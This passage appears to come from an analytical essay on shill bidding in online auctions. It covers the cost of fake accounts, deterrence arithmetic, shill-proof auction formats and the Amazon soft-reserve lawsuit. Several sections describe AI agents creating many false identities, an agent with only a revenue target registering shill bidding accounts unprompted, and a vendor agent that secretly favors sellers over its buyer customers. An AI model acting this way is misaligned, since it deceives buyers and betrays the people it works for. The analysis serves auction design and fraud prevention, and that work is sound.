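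Suppose the average gain is $30 and the operator catches 5 percent of shill bids. In the watch auction, a success brings in $135 and a mistake costs $101, so the gain averages $30 if the hidden bidding stops in time in about 56 percent of auctions. The table gives the expected loss per lot in four cases.

| Identity that places the bids | Cost of replacing it (c) | Chance of attribution (q) | Penalty on the principal (F) | Expected loss per lot |
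|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's established account | $2,000 | None | None | $100.00 |
| Agent's new account | $2 | None | None | $0.10 |
| Agent's new account | $2 | 20% | $2,000 | $20.10 |
| Agent's new account | $2 | 20% | $3,000 | $30.10 |

The risk of losing the friend's account is enough to deter shill bidding even if nobody ever connects it to the seller, but the risk of losing the agent's account is far too small. The seller may also have a $2,000 account, but it is at risk only if the operator traces the agent to the seller. At a 20 percent chance of attribution, losing that account adds only $20 to the expected loss, so cheating is still profitable. The penalty has to exceed about $3,000 to make cheating unprofitable.

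These numbers are illustrative, and p is especially hard to measure because an operator doesn't see the shill bids it misses. But they show where effort is worthwhile. Doubling the chance of either catching a bid or attributing it halves the necessary penalty to about $1,500. Raising the cost of a new account from $2 to $5 changes almost nothing. The assumption that the seller keeps the gain also matters little while p is low, since a refund after every catch would cost the seller only $1.50 per lot.

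A penalty of $3,000 per lot is high by past standards. The father and son who settled with New York in 2004 paid $10,000 over 165 auctions, or about $61 each. Because that settlement covered all their auctions at once, the relevant probability is the chance of ever facing such a case. At $61 per lot, that chance would have to be about 50 percent to cancel out a gain of $30 per lot. Prison alone could bring the average penalty to $3,000 if one attributed case in a hundred led to a sentence that the seller would pay $300,000 to avoid.

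Cheap accounts make bans less painful, and they also make shill bids harder to catch because the controller can discard accounts before anyone bans them. Using a new account for every lot would cost the controller $2 each time and leave the operator no bidding history to examine. If this cut the chance of getting caught from 5 percent to 1 percent, the expected cost under a $3,000 penalty would fall from about $30 to $8.

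### What a new account costs

Most sites check a new user by sending a code to a phone. Vendors with racks of SIM cards sell the use of phone numbers to receive these codes, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices for more than 500 sites. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. One verification cost $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The worldwide average was $0.12 for an Amazon account and $0.08 for one on Shopify, which provides software for online shops.

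Prices were much higher in Australia ($3.24) and Japan ($4.93), which the researchers attribute to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. National rules on phone numbers can evidently make fake accounts many times more expensive. But even at the Japanese price, a 5 percent chance of losing the account costs the seller an average of only about 25 cents per lot.

When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large provider worked 21 percent of the time and those from another more than 90 percent. Many sites block virtual numbers, but numbers on physical SIM cards look like any other customer's. At a 21 percent success rate, getting a working account would take about five attempts, which would cost $1.24 at the average US price. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

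The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index measures only the phone check. According to its *Methodology*, the index's averages give more weight to verifications that vendors have in large supply. A bidding account may also need a working payment card, a delivery address or an identity document. If these requirements raised the cost of an account to $50, the expected loss without attribution would still be $2.50 per lot.

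Requiring bidders to have older accounts may not help much either, because people sell those too. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, a 2024 study, found more than 38,000 listings on open marketplaces and fewer than 100 on underground forums. Accounts that can bid may be scarcer than social media accounts.

### The cost of distrusting newcomers

If new accounts are easy to get, an operator could treat all newcomers with suspicion. Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much this would hurt honest people in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players meet at random in each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Some players leave after every round, and the same number of newcomers replace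 them.

Everyone can cooperate when players must keep their names, because the others will punish a cheat in the next round. But a cheat who can change names freely comes back as a newcomer and escapes punishment. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this whitewashing and still relies on Friedman and Resnick's argument.

One way to deter cheating is for everybody to stop cooperating after any cheating at all. This works in theory, but a single malicious player or accidental error destroys all cooperation. A more robust way is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time. Newcomers put up with it because they will do better once they have a record, and a player who starts again under a new name has to go through it again.

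Distrust of newcomers also hurts the honest ones. If a share α of players leaves in each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). That is about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.89 when a fifth do, so distrust lowers the average payoff more in a market with many newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. Established players must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to established players.

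They point to similar habits on eBay at the time. Sellers might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. These habits barely affect shill bidders, who usually lose the auction, so nobody has to trust them or send them goods. The operator would have to put new accounts at a disadvantage itself, for example by limiting how much they can bid.

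An entry fee would be the simplest form of dues. Without any attribution, losing an account would have to cost $600 to deter a $30 gain. The watch buyer, who was willing to pay $1,000 and paid $810, came out only $190 ahead and wouldn't pay a $600 fee for the chance to bid. Friedman and Resnick found the same problem when people differ in wealth, because a fee high enough to deter rich cheats keeps poorer honest people out. A deposit that honest bidders get back is easier to defend, though they still have to find the money. Friedman and Resnick also propose giving each person one pseudonym that they can't replace, which requires someone to check that each pseudonym belongs to a different person.

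Newer designs try to remove the advantage of having many accounts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers of services to AI agents by following payments outward from people the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings was about 23 times harder than under a standard method and cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) allows a payment only if a chain of trusted parties has enough unused credit to cover it. Creating new identities gives an attacker no extra credit, and losses stayed limited in tests with up to 10,000 false identities.

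Neither design targets shill bidding, and a shill doesn't need a good rating. An auction site could adapt the idea by basing an account's bidding limit on its links to established customers. Real newcomers with no such links would then start with very low limits, so they would still face some of the disadvantage that Friedman and Resnick described.

### One controller, many identities

Software can open accounts faster than a person can. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, investigators from the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per person (Fortune, 2026). A second Fortune article (2026) reports that one of the investigators, Gal Nagli, had his own agent register a million users. Moltbook had almost no safeguards against this, so a marketplace with ordinary checks should be better at preventing it.

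*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined registries where money was at stake. They follow a standard called ERC-8004, which lets anyone register an AI agent on a blockchain and lets others review it. An agent's owner can't review it, a rule that resembles a ban on sellers bidding for their own goods. But the software checks only the owner's registered address, so the owner can put money in a new wallet and post a review from there. For the typical agent, one top rating was enough to lift the average score past 90 out of 100. Posting that rating cost between about a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain.

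All of this can happen without the seller planning it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that wants a better reputation and registers many identities to vouch for one another. In arrangement B, an agent given only a revenue target could similarly register a set of bidding accounts.

*Agent Bazaar* tested what one principal gains from controlling several sellers when replacing them is free. In this used-car simulation, Karten and colleagues let the principal run up to nine of the twelve sellers. They ran each setting three times, for 50 rounds each time. Buyers saw up to five randomly selected listings at a time, without sellers' names. The false sellers all offered poor cars but wrote in five different styles, from formal to casual, so that their listings wouldn't look alike.

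The principal's share of revenue never exceeded 17 percent. Whether the principal ran three false sellers or nine, each averaged less than 2 percent of the market. With nine false sellers, each of the three honest ones took almost 30 percent. A false identity therefore earned much less than an honest one, but the principal could make up some of the difference by running more false identities.

The AI buyers could have done better by consistently using sellers' reputation scores, which fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 for false sellers and stayed nearly perfect for honest ones. When the researchers told buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash to be skeptical and to check prices against descriptions, the revenue share of six false sellers fell by roughly 30 percent. A smaller model trained for the task detected 92 percent of false sellers, up from 88 percent before training, but its rate of purchases from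 them was still 11 percent.

The starting score of 0.8 helped the principal, because every new identity began with a good reputation it hadn't earned. Friedman and Resnick's argument is a reason to start newcomers lower, though this would disadvantage honest ones somewhat. The researchers did not test a lower starting score.

*Agent Bazaar* is probably too optimistic about shill bidding because its cheats are sellers rather than bidders. A buyer who receives a poor car knows it and can vote the seller down, but a buyer who pays $960 for a watch after a shill has raised the price sees nothing wrong, and nobody rates the losing bidder. A shill's identity could therefore last much longer than a dishonest seller's, and the controller would rarely have to replace it.

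### Whether the comparison with human shills breaks down

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that starting another copy of an AI model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or setting up a company. If they are right, rules that deter human shills through fear of a ban may not work against agents, because a banned agent is easy to replace.

The contrast with the past is smaller than this suggests, because easily created identities were already a problem. The three men in the 2001 eBay art case used more than 40 accounts with false details, but they lacked cheap labor. The jeweler Ezra Dweck's employees allegedly placed more than 232,000 bids in about a year. If each bid took half a minute, that would be more than 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. An agent would eliminate most of that work.

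Besides the agent, the seller needs an account to list the watch, the watch itself, and somewhere to receive the money, all of which are harder to replace than a bidding account. In the UK Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5267266*, eBay's payment company couldn't validate a seller's passport, put her balance of more than £1,400 on hold for 180 days, and then suspended it permanently. The case had nothing to do with shill bidding, but an operator whose terms allowed it could hold a suspected shill seller's money in the same way.

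For a private seller, the sum at risk may be too small to deter shill bidding. After a 10 percent fee, the seller of the $960 watch is owed $864, far less than the $3,000 penalty needed when the chance of attribution is 20 percent. The operator also has to act before it pays the seller. An unusual watch adds some protection because relisting it under another name could identify the seller, which isn't a risk with mass-produced headphones.

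Seller accounts are replaceable too. Business Insider found that Amazon bans fraudulent sellers along with other accounts it suspects they own, and blacklists their business names, locations and internet addresses. But thousands of brokers openly sold replacement accounts, from a few hundred dollars for a new one to thousands for others. Suppose a new account costs $300, and a seller's secret bidding has a 5 percent chance of being caught and, if caught, a 20 percent chance of being traced to the seller. The expected loss from a ban is then $3 per lot.

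The risk of losing a good account also deters only sellers who plan to keep it. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44 percent before they left the site. A seller who is about to retire or has just one watch to sell has little future business to protect.

### Records and witnesses

Another reply is that software leaves records. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it. Wallets that shared a funding source accounted for 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. After they removed those wallets' reviews, 87 percent of the rated agents on one blockchain, Base, had no valid reviews left. Shared funding is strong evidence of coordination, but it doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets or show who that person is.

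Blockchain payments are public, which made this possible. An auction site sees its own logs and some payment details, but the most useful records are elsewhere. The seller's instruction to the agent may be on the seller's computer or with the company that supplied the agent. The site may need a court order to get it, and a seller who runs the agent at home can delete it.

Replacing human shills with agents also removes witnesses. A friend or employee may confess, fall out with the seller or testify in return for leniency. In the spoofing case against Michael Coscia, his programmer's testimony helped show what he had intended. An agent won't approach prosecutors on its own, although its log, if it survives, could be more exact than anyone's memory. The change probably helps careful cheats and hurts careless ones, so it's unclear whether it makes attribution easier or harder overall.

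Identifying the seller behind an agent is of limited use if the operator can't collect the penalty. Arbel and colleagues note that the person behind an agent may be abroad, dead, hard to find or unable to pay. If the operator collects a $3,000 penalty from only half of the sellers it identifies, the penalty deters no better than a $1,500 one collected from all of them.

Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents run a new kind of company, with identifiable human owners and its own money and computing power. Courts could take the company's assets, so agents that needed those assets would have a reason to obey the law. This could help where no person is well placed to control an agent. It seems less useful for shill bidding, because the seller is usually the person who gains from the fake bids. Arbel and colleagues accept that few would adopt the scheme voluntarily, and a seller who wanted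 to cheat would be among the least likely to do so.

### Many lots at once

Agents let one seller cheat in many auctions at once, which weakens any penalty that applies only once. Suppose a dealer lists 100 lots, uses a separate agent to bid on each, and gains $3,000 in total. Each agent has a 5 percent chance of being caught, and a caught agent has a 20 percent chance of being traced to the dealer, so the chance of both is 1 percent per lot. If the outcomes are independent across lots, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one agent is caught and traced to the dealer.

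If the dealer then loses a seller account worth $3,000, the expected loss is only about $1,900, so the scheme is still profitable. The account would have to be worth about $4,700 to deter the dealer. With 1,000 lots, attribution is almost certain, but the account would have to be worth about $30,000. A penalty for each lot avoids this problem because it grows with the gain, but it works only if the operator goes back and finds the other lots after identifying the dealer once.

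Assuming that each agent is caught independently favors the dealer, because a hundred agents running on the same software may make similar bids at similar times, so catching one could expose the rest. A dozen friends bidding for a human seller would bid in more varied ways.

In arrangement B, the seller may never weigh the gain against the penalty, because the seller doesn't know about the bids. But a seller who suspects them still has to decide whether to check the agent's log. If shill bidding is profitable on average, the seller is better off not checking. A penalty for carelessness has to be large enough to make checking the better choice.

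Penalties should work best against the vendor in arrangement C. A company that supplies bidding software to thousands of customers can't easily return under another name, and the operator already knows who it is. With attribution certain, a 5 percent chance of getting caught and a $30 gain per lot, the penalty only has to exceed $600. Detection is the weak point, because the vendor's bidders are real customers and the customer whose limit the vendor ignored has lost no money. If the operator caught only one bid in 200, the penalty would have to exceed $6,000.

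## Choose a sale format in which hidden bids gain little

An operator that struggles to catch or trace shills can choose a sale format in which sellers gain less from shill bidding. If a different format cut the average gain per lot from $30 to $3, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from about $3,000 to about $300.

### The same hidden bid under two pricing rules

Suppose the three buyers of the watch submit sealed bids of $1,000, $800 and $600. Under a second-price rule, each can safely bid their full limit, because the winner pays only the runner-up's bid, which here is $800. If the seller secretly adds a bid of $950, the winner pays $950.

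Under a first-price rule, a buyer who bids their full limit gains nothing by winning, so buyers bid less than the watch is worth to them, which economists call shading. How much they shade depends on the competition they expect. If limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1,200, and everyone knows that three people are bidding, the standard result is that each bids two-thirds of their limit. The bids are then $667, $533 and $400. The winner still pays $667 if the seller adds a hidden bid of $660, but a hidden bid of $700 wins and leaves the seller with the watch and no money.

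These three buyers happen to pay less under the first-price rule. Averaged over all the limits buyers might have, though, both rules bring in $600, so a seller doesn't lose revenue by choosing the first-price rule.

### What a good reserve price does

In a second-price auction, a hidden bid works like a reserve price because nobody who bids less can win. A seller who has set the best reserve therefore has less reason to add a hidden bid. With a single buyer, a reserve of r sells the watch with probability 1 − r/1,200, so average revenue is r(1 − r/1,200), which is highest when r is $600. The best reserve is still $600 with more buyers.

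In this example, the information an open auction reveals as the price rises doesn't help the seller. Suppose the $800 bidder has just dropped out, and ignore the $10 steps. The seller knows that the last buyer's limit is between $800 and $1,200. Selling at that point brings in $800. A hidden bid that pushes the price to $850 works seven times out of eight and brings in $744 on average, and higher hidden bids bring in even less.

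This result depends on how buyers' limits are distributed. Economists call a distribution regular if v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) rises with the limit v, where F(v) is the share of buyers with limits up to v and f(v) is how common limits near v are. The even spread from zero to $1,200 is regular. If most buyers were casual shoppers who would pay about $300 and a few were collectors who would pay over $1,000, the distribution probably wouldn't be regular. Once the bidding passed $400, the seller would know that collectors were present and would want a higher reserve. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* shows that a high enough reserve removes the incentive to shill even when the distribution isn't regular, though the seller may lose some sales.

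The calculation also assumes that a seller who wins their own watch gets nothing for it. On a marketplace, the seller can often relist it. With a 10 percent fee and the same buyers returning, an honest seller keeps $720. A hidden bid of $850 leaves the seller with $765 if it succeeds, and $635 if it fails and the watch then sells for $800. The average is $749, so shill bidding is profitable again. The most profitable hidden bid would be $940, which would earn the seller an average of $49 more than selling honestly.

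An operator that wants sellers to rely on the reserve rather than hidden bids should therefore discourage relisting. It could make sellers wait several weeks before relisting an item whose winning bidder didn't pay, though this would also hurt honest sellers whose buyers back out. It should also stop charging more for higher reserves, since those fees give sellers a reason to use hidden bids.

It is less clear whether to announce the reserve. Katkar and Lucking-Reiley (2001), in *Public Versus Secret Reserve Prices in eBay Auctions*, sold 50 matched pairs of Pokémon cards, with a secret reserve on one card in each pair and an equally high public minimum bid on the other. Secret reserves made a sale less likely, put off serious bidders and lowered the expected price. But Compass Lexecon (2026) summarizes a study of online car auctions in which a seller's public reserve also signals the car's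 quality. The study's simulations suggest that a secret reserve could improve the seller's payoff by removing that signal. For an operator concerned about shills, a public reserve has the advantage that buyers can tell it apart from a rival's bid.

### When the seller knows more than the average

*Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) defines two levels of protection. An auction is weakly shill-proof if it has an equilibrium in which the seller's hidden accounts never make a serious bid. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own strategy, so the seller doesn't profit on average from shill bidding. An auction is strongly shill-proof if, in addition, the seller couldn't profit from shill bidding even if they knew every buyer's limit.

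In their model, a known number of places in the auction may each hold a real buyer or one of the seller's shills. Buyers' limits are drawn independently from a known, regular distribution. The shills know which places hold real buyers and see every action so far.

An English auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left, is weakly shill-proof if it has the best reserve price. With no reserve, it is not even weakly shill-proof, because the seller would use shills to push the price up to what the reserve should have been. Even with the best reserve, it is not strongly shill-proof, because a seller who knows that a bidder's limit is $1,000 can bid the price up to just below it.

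In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. A shill bid ends the sale at once and the seller receives nothing, so shill bidding doesn't help even a seller who knows the most each buyer would pay. Komo and colleagues prove that, among auctions where everyone sees every action, the Dutch auction with the best reserve price is the only revenue-maximizing format that is strongly shill-proof.

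Their results also show that a revenue-maximizing auction can have at most two of these three properties: each bidder acts only once, bidders can safely bid their true limits, and the auction is weakly shill-proof. The sealed second-price auction is not weakly shill-proof, the sealed first-price auction requires bidders to bid below their true limits, and the English auction takes many rounds. Hybrids can shorten the process. One runs as an English auction up to a certain price and then takes sealed second-price bids from the remaining bidders. Another, used in fish auctions in Honolulu and Sydney, starts at an intermediate price, which rises if anyone bids and falls if nobody does.

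The second-price result is consistent with the earlier point about reserves because the two make different assumptions about what the seller can see. If the seller must place the hidden bid without seeing the others, a sealed second-price auction with the best reserve gives the seller no reason to shill in the regular case. Komo and colleagues assume that shills can see the earlier bids, which gives the seller a reason to use them.

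*Identity-Compatible Auctions* points out that on a site with automatic bidding, a seller can learn how much a real buyer will pay by placing a high bid from a hidden account, watching how far the buyer's automatic bids rise, and then retracting the high bid. An agent could do this on every lot. If the hidden account wins instead, the seller can relist the item knowing from the bidding history what the buyers were willing to pay. An operator can limit this by banning retractions, or by canceling every automatic bid that a retracted bid triggered and hiding those bids from the seller.

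### Hiding the number of bidders

Komo and colleagues fix the number of places for bidders in advance, so a seller can't make the auction look busier by adding more. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* instead assumes that the number of real buyers is random, false identities are free, and no participant knows who controls the other identities. These assumptions better fit a market where a new account costs a few dollars.

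A shill can raise the price in a first-price auction that reveals the number of bidders, even with a bid too low to win. Under the earlier assumptions, the $1,000 buyer bids $667 against two rivals but $750 against three, so one extra account that bids a dollar earns the seller another $83. The same problem affects a Dutch auction if buyers can see how many accounts have joined.

The study calls auctions that reveal the number of bidders "lit" and those that conceal it "dark". It considers three properties: a seller who knows the buyers' limits gains nothing from shill bids, nobody ends up worse off for taking part, and buyers gain nothing from false identities. It proves that no revenue-maximizing lit auction can combine the first property with either of the others. A dark first-price auction with the right reserve price has all three, and is essentially the only revenue-maximizing dark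 format that does. The first-price rule stops a shill bid from setting the winner's payment, and concealment stops extra accounts from changing what buyers offer.

Bidders' false identities matter most in auctions with several stages. Suppose suppliers submit opening bids for a contract and the lowest few advance to a live final. A supplier can enter the same opening bid from enough accounts to fill every place in the final. If that bid is the lowest, the supplier's extra accounts withdraw and it wins without cutting its price.

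In the study's main model, honest lit and dark auctions raise the same revenue on average, so concealing the number costs the seller nothing. But buyers can no longer see whether a sale is busy, and the operator also has to hide indirect clues, such as how many people are watching the listing.

If the operator insists on showing the number of bidders, a fixed price is its best option under slightly stricter conditions. The seller chooses the price in advance and can't raise it when more buyers appear, so the seller has no reason to invent buyers. The study suggests that this may help explain why fixed prices now dominate eBay.

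### One auction, two outcomes

A format that passes these tests in theory may still not behave as expected. Komo and colleagues noted that the same auction might have one equilibrium with shilling and another without, but they hadn't found an example. *Coexistence of Shill-Proof and Non-Shill-Proof Equilibria in a Public Auction* (Marsh, 2026) constructs an auction that has both.

Each of three places has an even chance of holding a real buyer, and otherwise holds a shill. In the honest equilibrium, a shill in the first place never makes the low opening bid. A buyer in the second place who sees that bid therefore learns nothing about the third place, and still gives it a 50 percent chance of holding a real buyer. In the other equilibrium, a shill in the first place makes the low opening bid exactly when both later places hold real buyers, so a second buyer who sees the bid raises that estimate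 to 69 percent. Some second buyers then bid higher, which makes the shill's opening bid profitable.

Average revenue is about 3 percent higher in the equilibrium with shilling. Marsh warns that this difference doesn't measure the profit from shilling, because the real buyers also behave differently. The example is artificial, its rules are neither efficient nor revenue-maximizing, and it gives no reason to think that an ordinary Dutch auction has a second equilibrium with shilling. But it shows that an operator can't always judge a format from its rules alone, because shilling can also depend on what bidders expect.

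### Fake bids as false information

The theory so far covers one sale at a time. A regular bidder in first-price auctions learns from earlier results how much to offer, and a seller can corrupt those results. Foscari and colleagues studied a bidder who competes only against real bids but, after losing, sees either the highest real bid or a fake one, whichever is higher.

Suppose a dealer would pay $1,000 for a watch, and the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1,000. The dealer does best by bidding $500. If every record were corrupted by fake bids spread over the same range, a dealer who believed the records would think $667 was the best bid. If only half the records were corrupt, $577 would look best. Foscari and colleagues prove that fakes of this kind never lower the highest of the bids that look best, and that corrupting more records never lowers it either.

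A bidder can avoid the distortion by ignoring the reported bids and learning only from wins and losses, but it will learn more slowly. Its total shortfall compared with always making the best bid then grows roughly as the number of auctions to the power 2/3, rather than as its square root. Over 10,000 auctions, that is about 460 units instead of 100, ignoring constant factors. Foscari and colleagues also found a way to use the reports safely, but it requires knowing how the fake bids are distributed, which a real bidder wouldn't know.

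An operator that switches to first-price auctions should therefore limit what it tells losing bidders. It could tell bidders only whether they won, or report losing bids only from accounts whose owners it has verified. The first option is simpler, but honest newcomers would take longer to learn how much to bid.

### When the operator raises the price

All of these formats depend on the operator following its own rules. In a sealed second-price auction, the operator can see the $1,000 and $800 bids and charge the winner $990 by claiming that the runner-up bid that much, and the winner has no way to check.

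In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer has no incentive to break the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. Among the revenue-maximizing auctions they study, in which only winners pay, the first-price auction is the only credible format with a single round of sealed bids, because winners can check that they paid what they bid. Komo and colleagues show that every strongly shill-proof, revenue-maximizing auction is credible, and that every credible one is at least weakly shill-proof.

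The first-price auction loses some of this protection if the seller privately knows the lowest price they would accept. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the best first-price auction is then not credible, while the English auction still can be. Komo and colleagues also cite designs that use cryptography to hold the auctioneer to the rules.

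This problem is central to a lawsuit against Amazon. On August 31, 2026, the FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, and 22 states sued the company over the auctions in which sellers bid to advertise in its search results. According to the complaint, Amazon told advertisers that winners would pay one cent more than the next-highest bidder. From 2019, it allegedly added a surcharge to its main type of search ad without telling them. The complaint alleges that the surcharge has likely cost advertisers tens of billions of dollars.

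Amazon called the surcharge a "soft reserve price". Value Added Resource's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* explains that Amazon calculated it after the auction had determined the winner and the competitive price. If the soft reserve was higher than the competitive price, Amazon could charge it instead, up to the winner's bid. The complaint quotes internal documents describing an "invented auction participant" and a "proxy 2nd price that we calculate", and it calls these essentially shill bids. It alleges that advertisers paid their full bid 30 to 40 percent of the time in 2021 and about 80 percent of the time in 2024.

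Amazon replies that reserves are common in the industry and that nobody pays more than they bid. It says that since 2018, the page where advertisers set their bids has described a bid as the most they could pay. It calls the training materials that said otherwise outdated and little used, noting that only 928 people watched one video in two and a half years. It also argues that its ranking favors relevant ads over high bids. About 92 percent of the ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid, so it contends that competition alone would have priced the space below its market value.

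Amazon reports that the average winning bid fell by 50 percent from 2019 to 2024, while the average cost per click stayed flat after inflation. If both averages cover the same ads, winners were paying a much larger share of their bids by 2024, as the complaint alleges. Amazon could also have overcharged advertisers while costs stayed flat, because costs might otherwise have fallen. But better-matched ads may have been worth more to advertisers, and the court has not yet decided whether Amazon misled them.

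### How a secret price floor differs from a shill bid

The table applies three devices to a sealed second-price auction for the watch, where the real bids are $1,000, $800 and $600.

| Device | Result if the seller sets it at $950 | Result if the seller sets it at $1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reserve price | The buyer pays $950 | The watch doesn't sell |
| Shill bid | The buyer pays $950 | The seller wins their own watch |
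| Soft reserve | The buyer pays $950 | The buyer pays $1,000 |

At $950, the three devices cost the buyer the same amount. The shill bid and a secret soft reserve also mislead the buyer in a similar way, because the buyer believes a rival set the price. At $1,100, only the soft reserve doesn't risk losing the sale, because whoever applies it already knows the winning bid, while a shill bidder has to guess where the buyer will stop.

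A soft reserve also needs no false identity, so an operator has no second account to find or ban. A rule against bids by or for the seller might not cover it, since nobody places a bid. An operator that wants sellers to trust its shill rule should extend it to any undisclosed adjustment, including its own, that raises the price after bidding.

Google's disputed Project Bernanke depended partly on the second-highest bid setting the price. According to court filings, the program changed the two highest bids from Google's own buying service. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* notes that Google moved its Ad Manager auctions to a first-price rule in 2019 and usually doesn't disclose the number of advertisers, so they resemble the dark first-price format. Some of the allegations against Google therefore couldn't apply to the newer auctions. But Google still says it uses past bids to adjust its minimum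 prices, so a high bid could raise the price in later auctions. Gizmodo cites a 2025 Bloomberg report on potential FTC investigations into Google's and Amazon's ad auctions.

### Whether bidders can notice

Amazon argues that advertisers adjust their bids based on what they pay and win, regardless of what they have read about the auction. *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions* (Gans, 2026) examines when this adjustment would work. The paper assumes the alleged pricing rule without judging whether the allegations are true. Gans has consulted for Amazon on unrelated matters.

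Whether an advertiser can detect a false second-price description depends on what the operator reports. If the report flags each win where the charge equaled the bid, such as a $10 charge on a $10 bid, one flag refutes the description, assuming that exact ties never happen. If the advertiser sees only how often it wins and what it pays on average, high charges could instead be due to strong rivals. In that case, an advertiser that trusts the description and keeps bidding its full value never finds out that the description is false.

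An advertiser who suspects a soft reserve can test for it by comparing the results of two bids. Suppose a bid of $6 wins 50 auctions out of 100 and a bid of $10 wins 60. In a true second-price auction, the first 50 wins cost the same at either bid, and each of the ten extra wins costs between $6 and $10. If a soft reserve makes the advertiser pay its full bid every time, the total rises from $300 to $600, so each extra win adds $30 to the total, more than the $10 maximum possible in a second-price auction.

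Few advertisers will run this test if they trust the platform. Gans shows that an advertiser that has only slight doubts and sets each bid for immediate profit will lower its bid only slightly, so it learns very little. The minimum number of auctions it needs before it thinks a soft reserve is more likely than not is inversely proportional to its initial doubt, so the minimum is ten times as high for an advertiser that starts with a 1 in 1,000 suspicion as for one that starts at 1 in 100.

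Once similar advertisers all know about the soft reserve, they bid less than the ad is worth to them, and the soft reserve raises no more revenue than an honest second-price auction. Any extra revenue from such advertisers therefore comes from those who haven't adjusted their bids. When only some have adjusted, an ad slot can also go to an advertiser who values it less than a losing bidder does. Gans cautions that the 80 percent figure in the complaint is how often winners paid their own bid, not how much they overpaid.

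Advertisers often lack even basic information. An agency executive told Digiday that about 70 percent of the time, the detailed logs from independent ad-buying platforms don't include the auction type. An industry executive quoted by AdExchanger said that most advertisers couldn't check Amazon's pricing promise themselves.

Under a useful transparency standard, any auction site would state its pricing rule before bidding opens and announce changes before they take effect. After each sale, it would tell the winner whether a rival's bid, a reserve or the winner's own bid set the price, without revealing any rival's identity or limit. These reports would expose an undisclosed soft reserve if they were truthful, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample against the original bids. They wouldn't expose an ordinary shill, because the operator would honestly report the shill's bid as a rival's.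 Someone who buys only once can't learn from repeated results, so they depend entirely on the audit.

### Comparing the formats

| Format | Can a hidden losing bid raise the price of this sale? | What hidden bidders or the operator can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English auction | Yes, although a good reserve makes it less profitable | Exploit knowledge of buyers' limits, or relist after a mistake | Takes many rounds |
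| Sealed second-price auction | Yes | The operator can also invent the second price | Buyers have to trust the operator |
| Sealed first-price auction, number of bidders shown | No | Add accounts to make buyers expect more competition | Buyers have to work out how much to shade |
| Sealed first-price auction, number hidden | No | Distort what repeat bidders learn | Shading, and less openness |
| Dutch auction | No | Add accounts if buyers can see the number | Shading, and buyers have to watch the clock |
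| Fixed price | No, because there is no bidding | Fake sales or offers to make demand look stronger | Less revenue when several buyers want the item |

A fixed price can bring in significantly less than an auction. If three buyers always turned up with limits spread evenly from zero to $1,200, an auction with a $600 reserve would bring in $637.50 on average. The best fixed price, about $756, would result in a sale three-quarters of the time and bring in $567 on average, 11 percent less.

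The first-price rule mostly shifts work to buyers, who must decide how far below their own valuation to bid. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, studied an advertising platform that changed from second-price to first-price auctions. Bidders lowered their bids, but not by enough given the competition they faced, so they overpaid. Occasional watch buyers probably would too. A buyer's own agent could calculate the right bid if it had reliable information and worked only for the buyer.

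No auction format protects a buyer from a disloyal agent. In arrangement C, where one vendor serves both sides and favors the seller, the vendor knows that its customer will pay up to $1,000. It doesn't need a false rival under a first-price rule, because it can bid $990 for that customer, and in a Dutch auction it can accept at $990. A fixed price does protect the buyer if the seller sets it before learning anything from the vendor.

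The theory also assumes that each buyer's limit is independent of everyone else's. Watch collectors may care about resale value and treat a rival's bid as evidence of what the watch is worth. Open auctions can then raise more money, because buyers grow more confident as they see others bid. But Komo and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Laurent Lamy showing that this advantage disappears when buyers allow for the possibility of fake bids. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* also supports the dark first-price auction in such cases, under additional conditions.

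When a seller auctions several similar items, a shill bid on the first can also raise the prices of the rest. Komo and colleagues doubt that any auction design can fully prevent this, so the operator would still have to look for hidden links between sellers and bidders.

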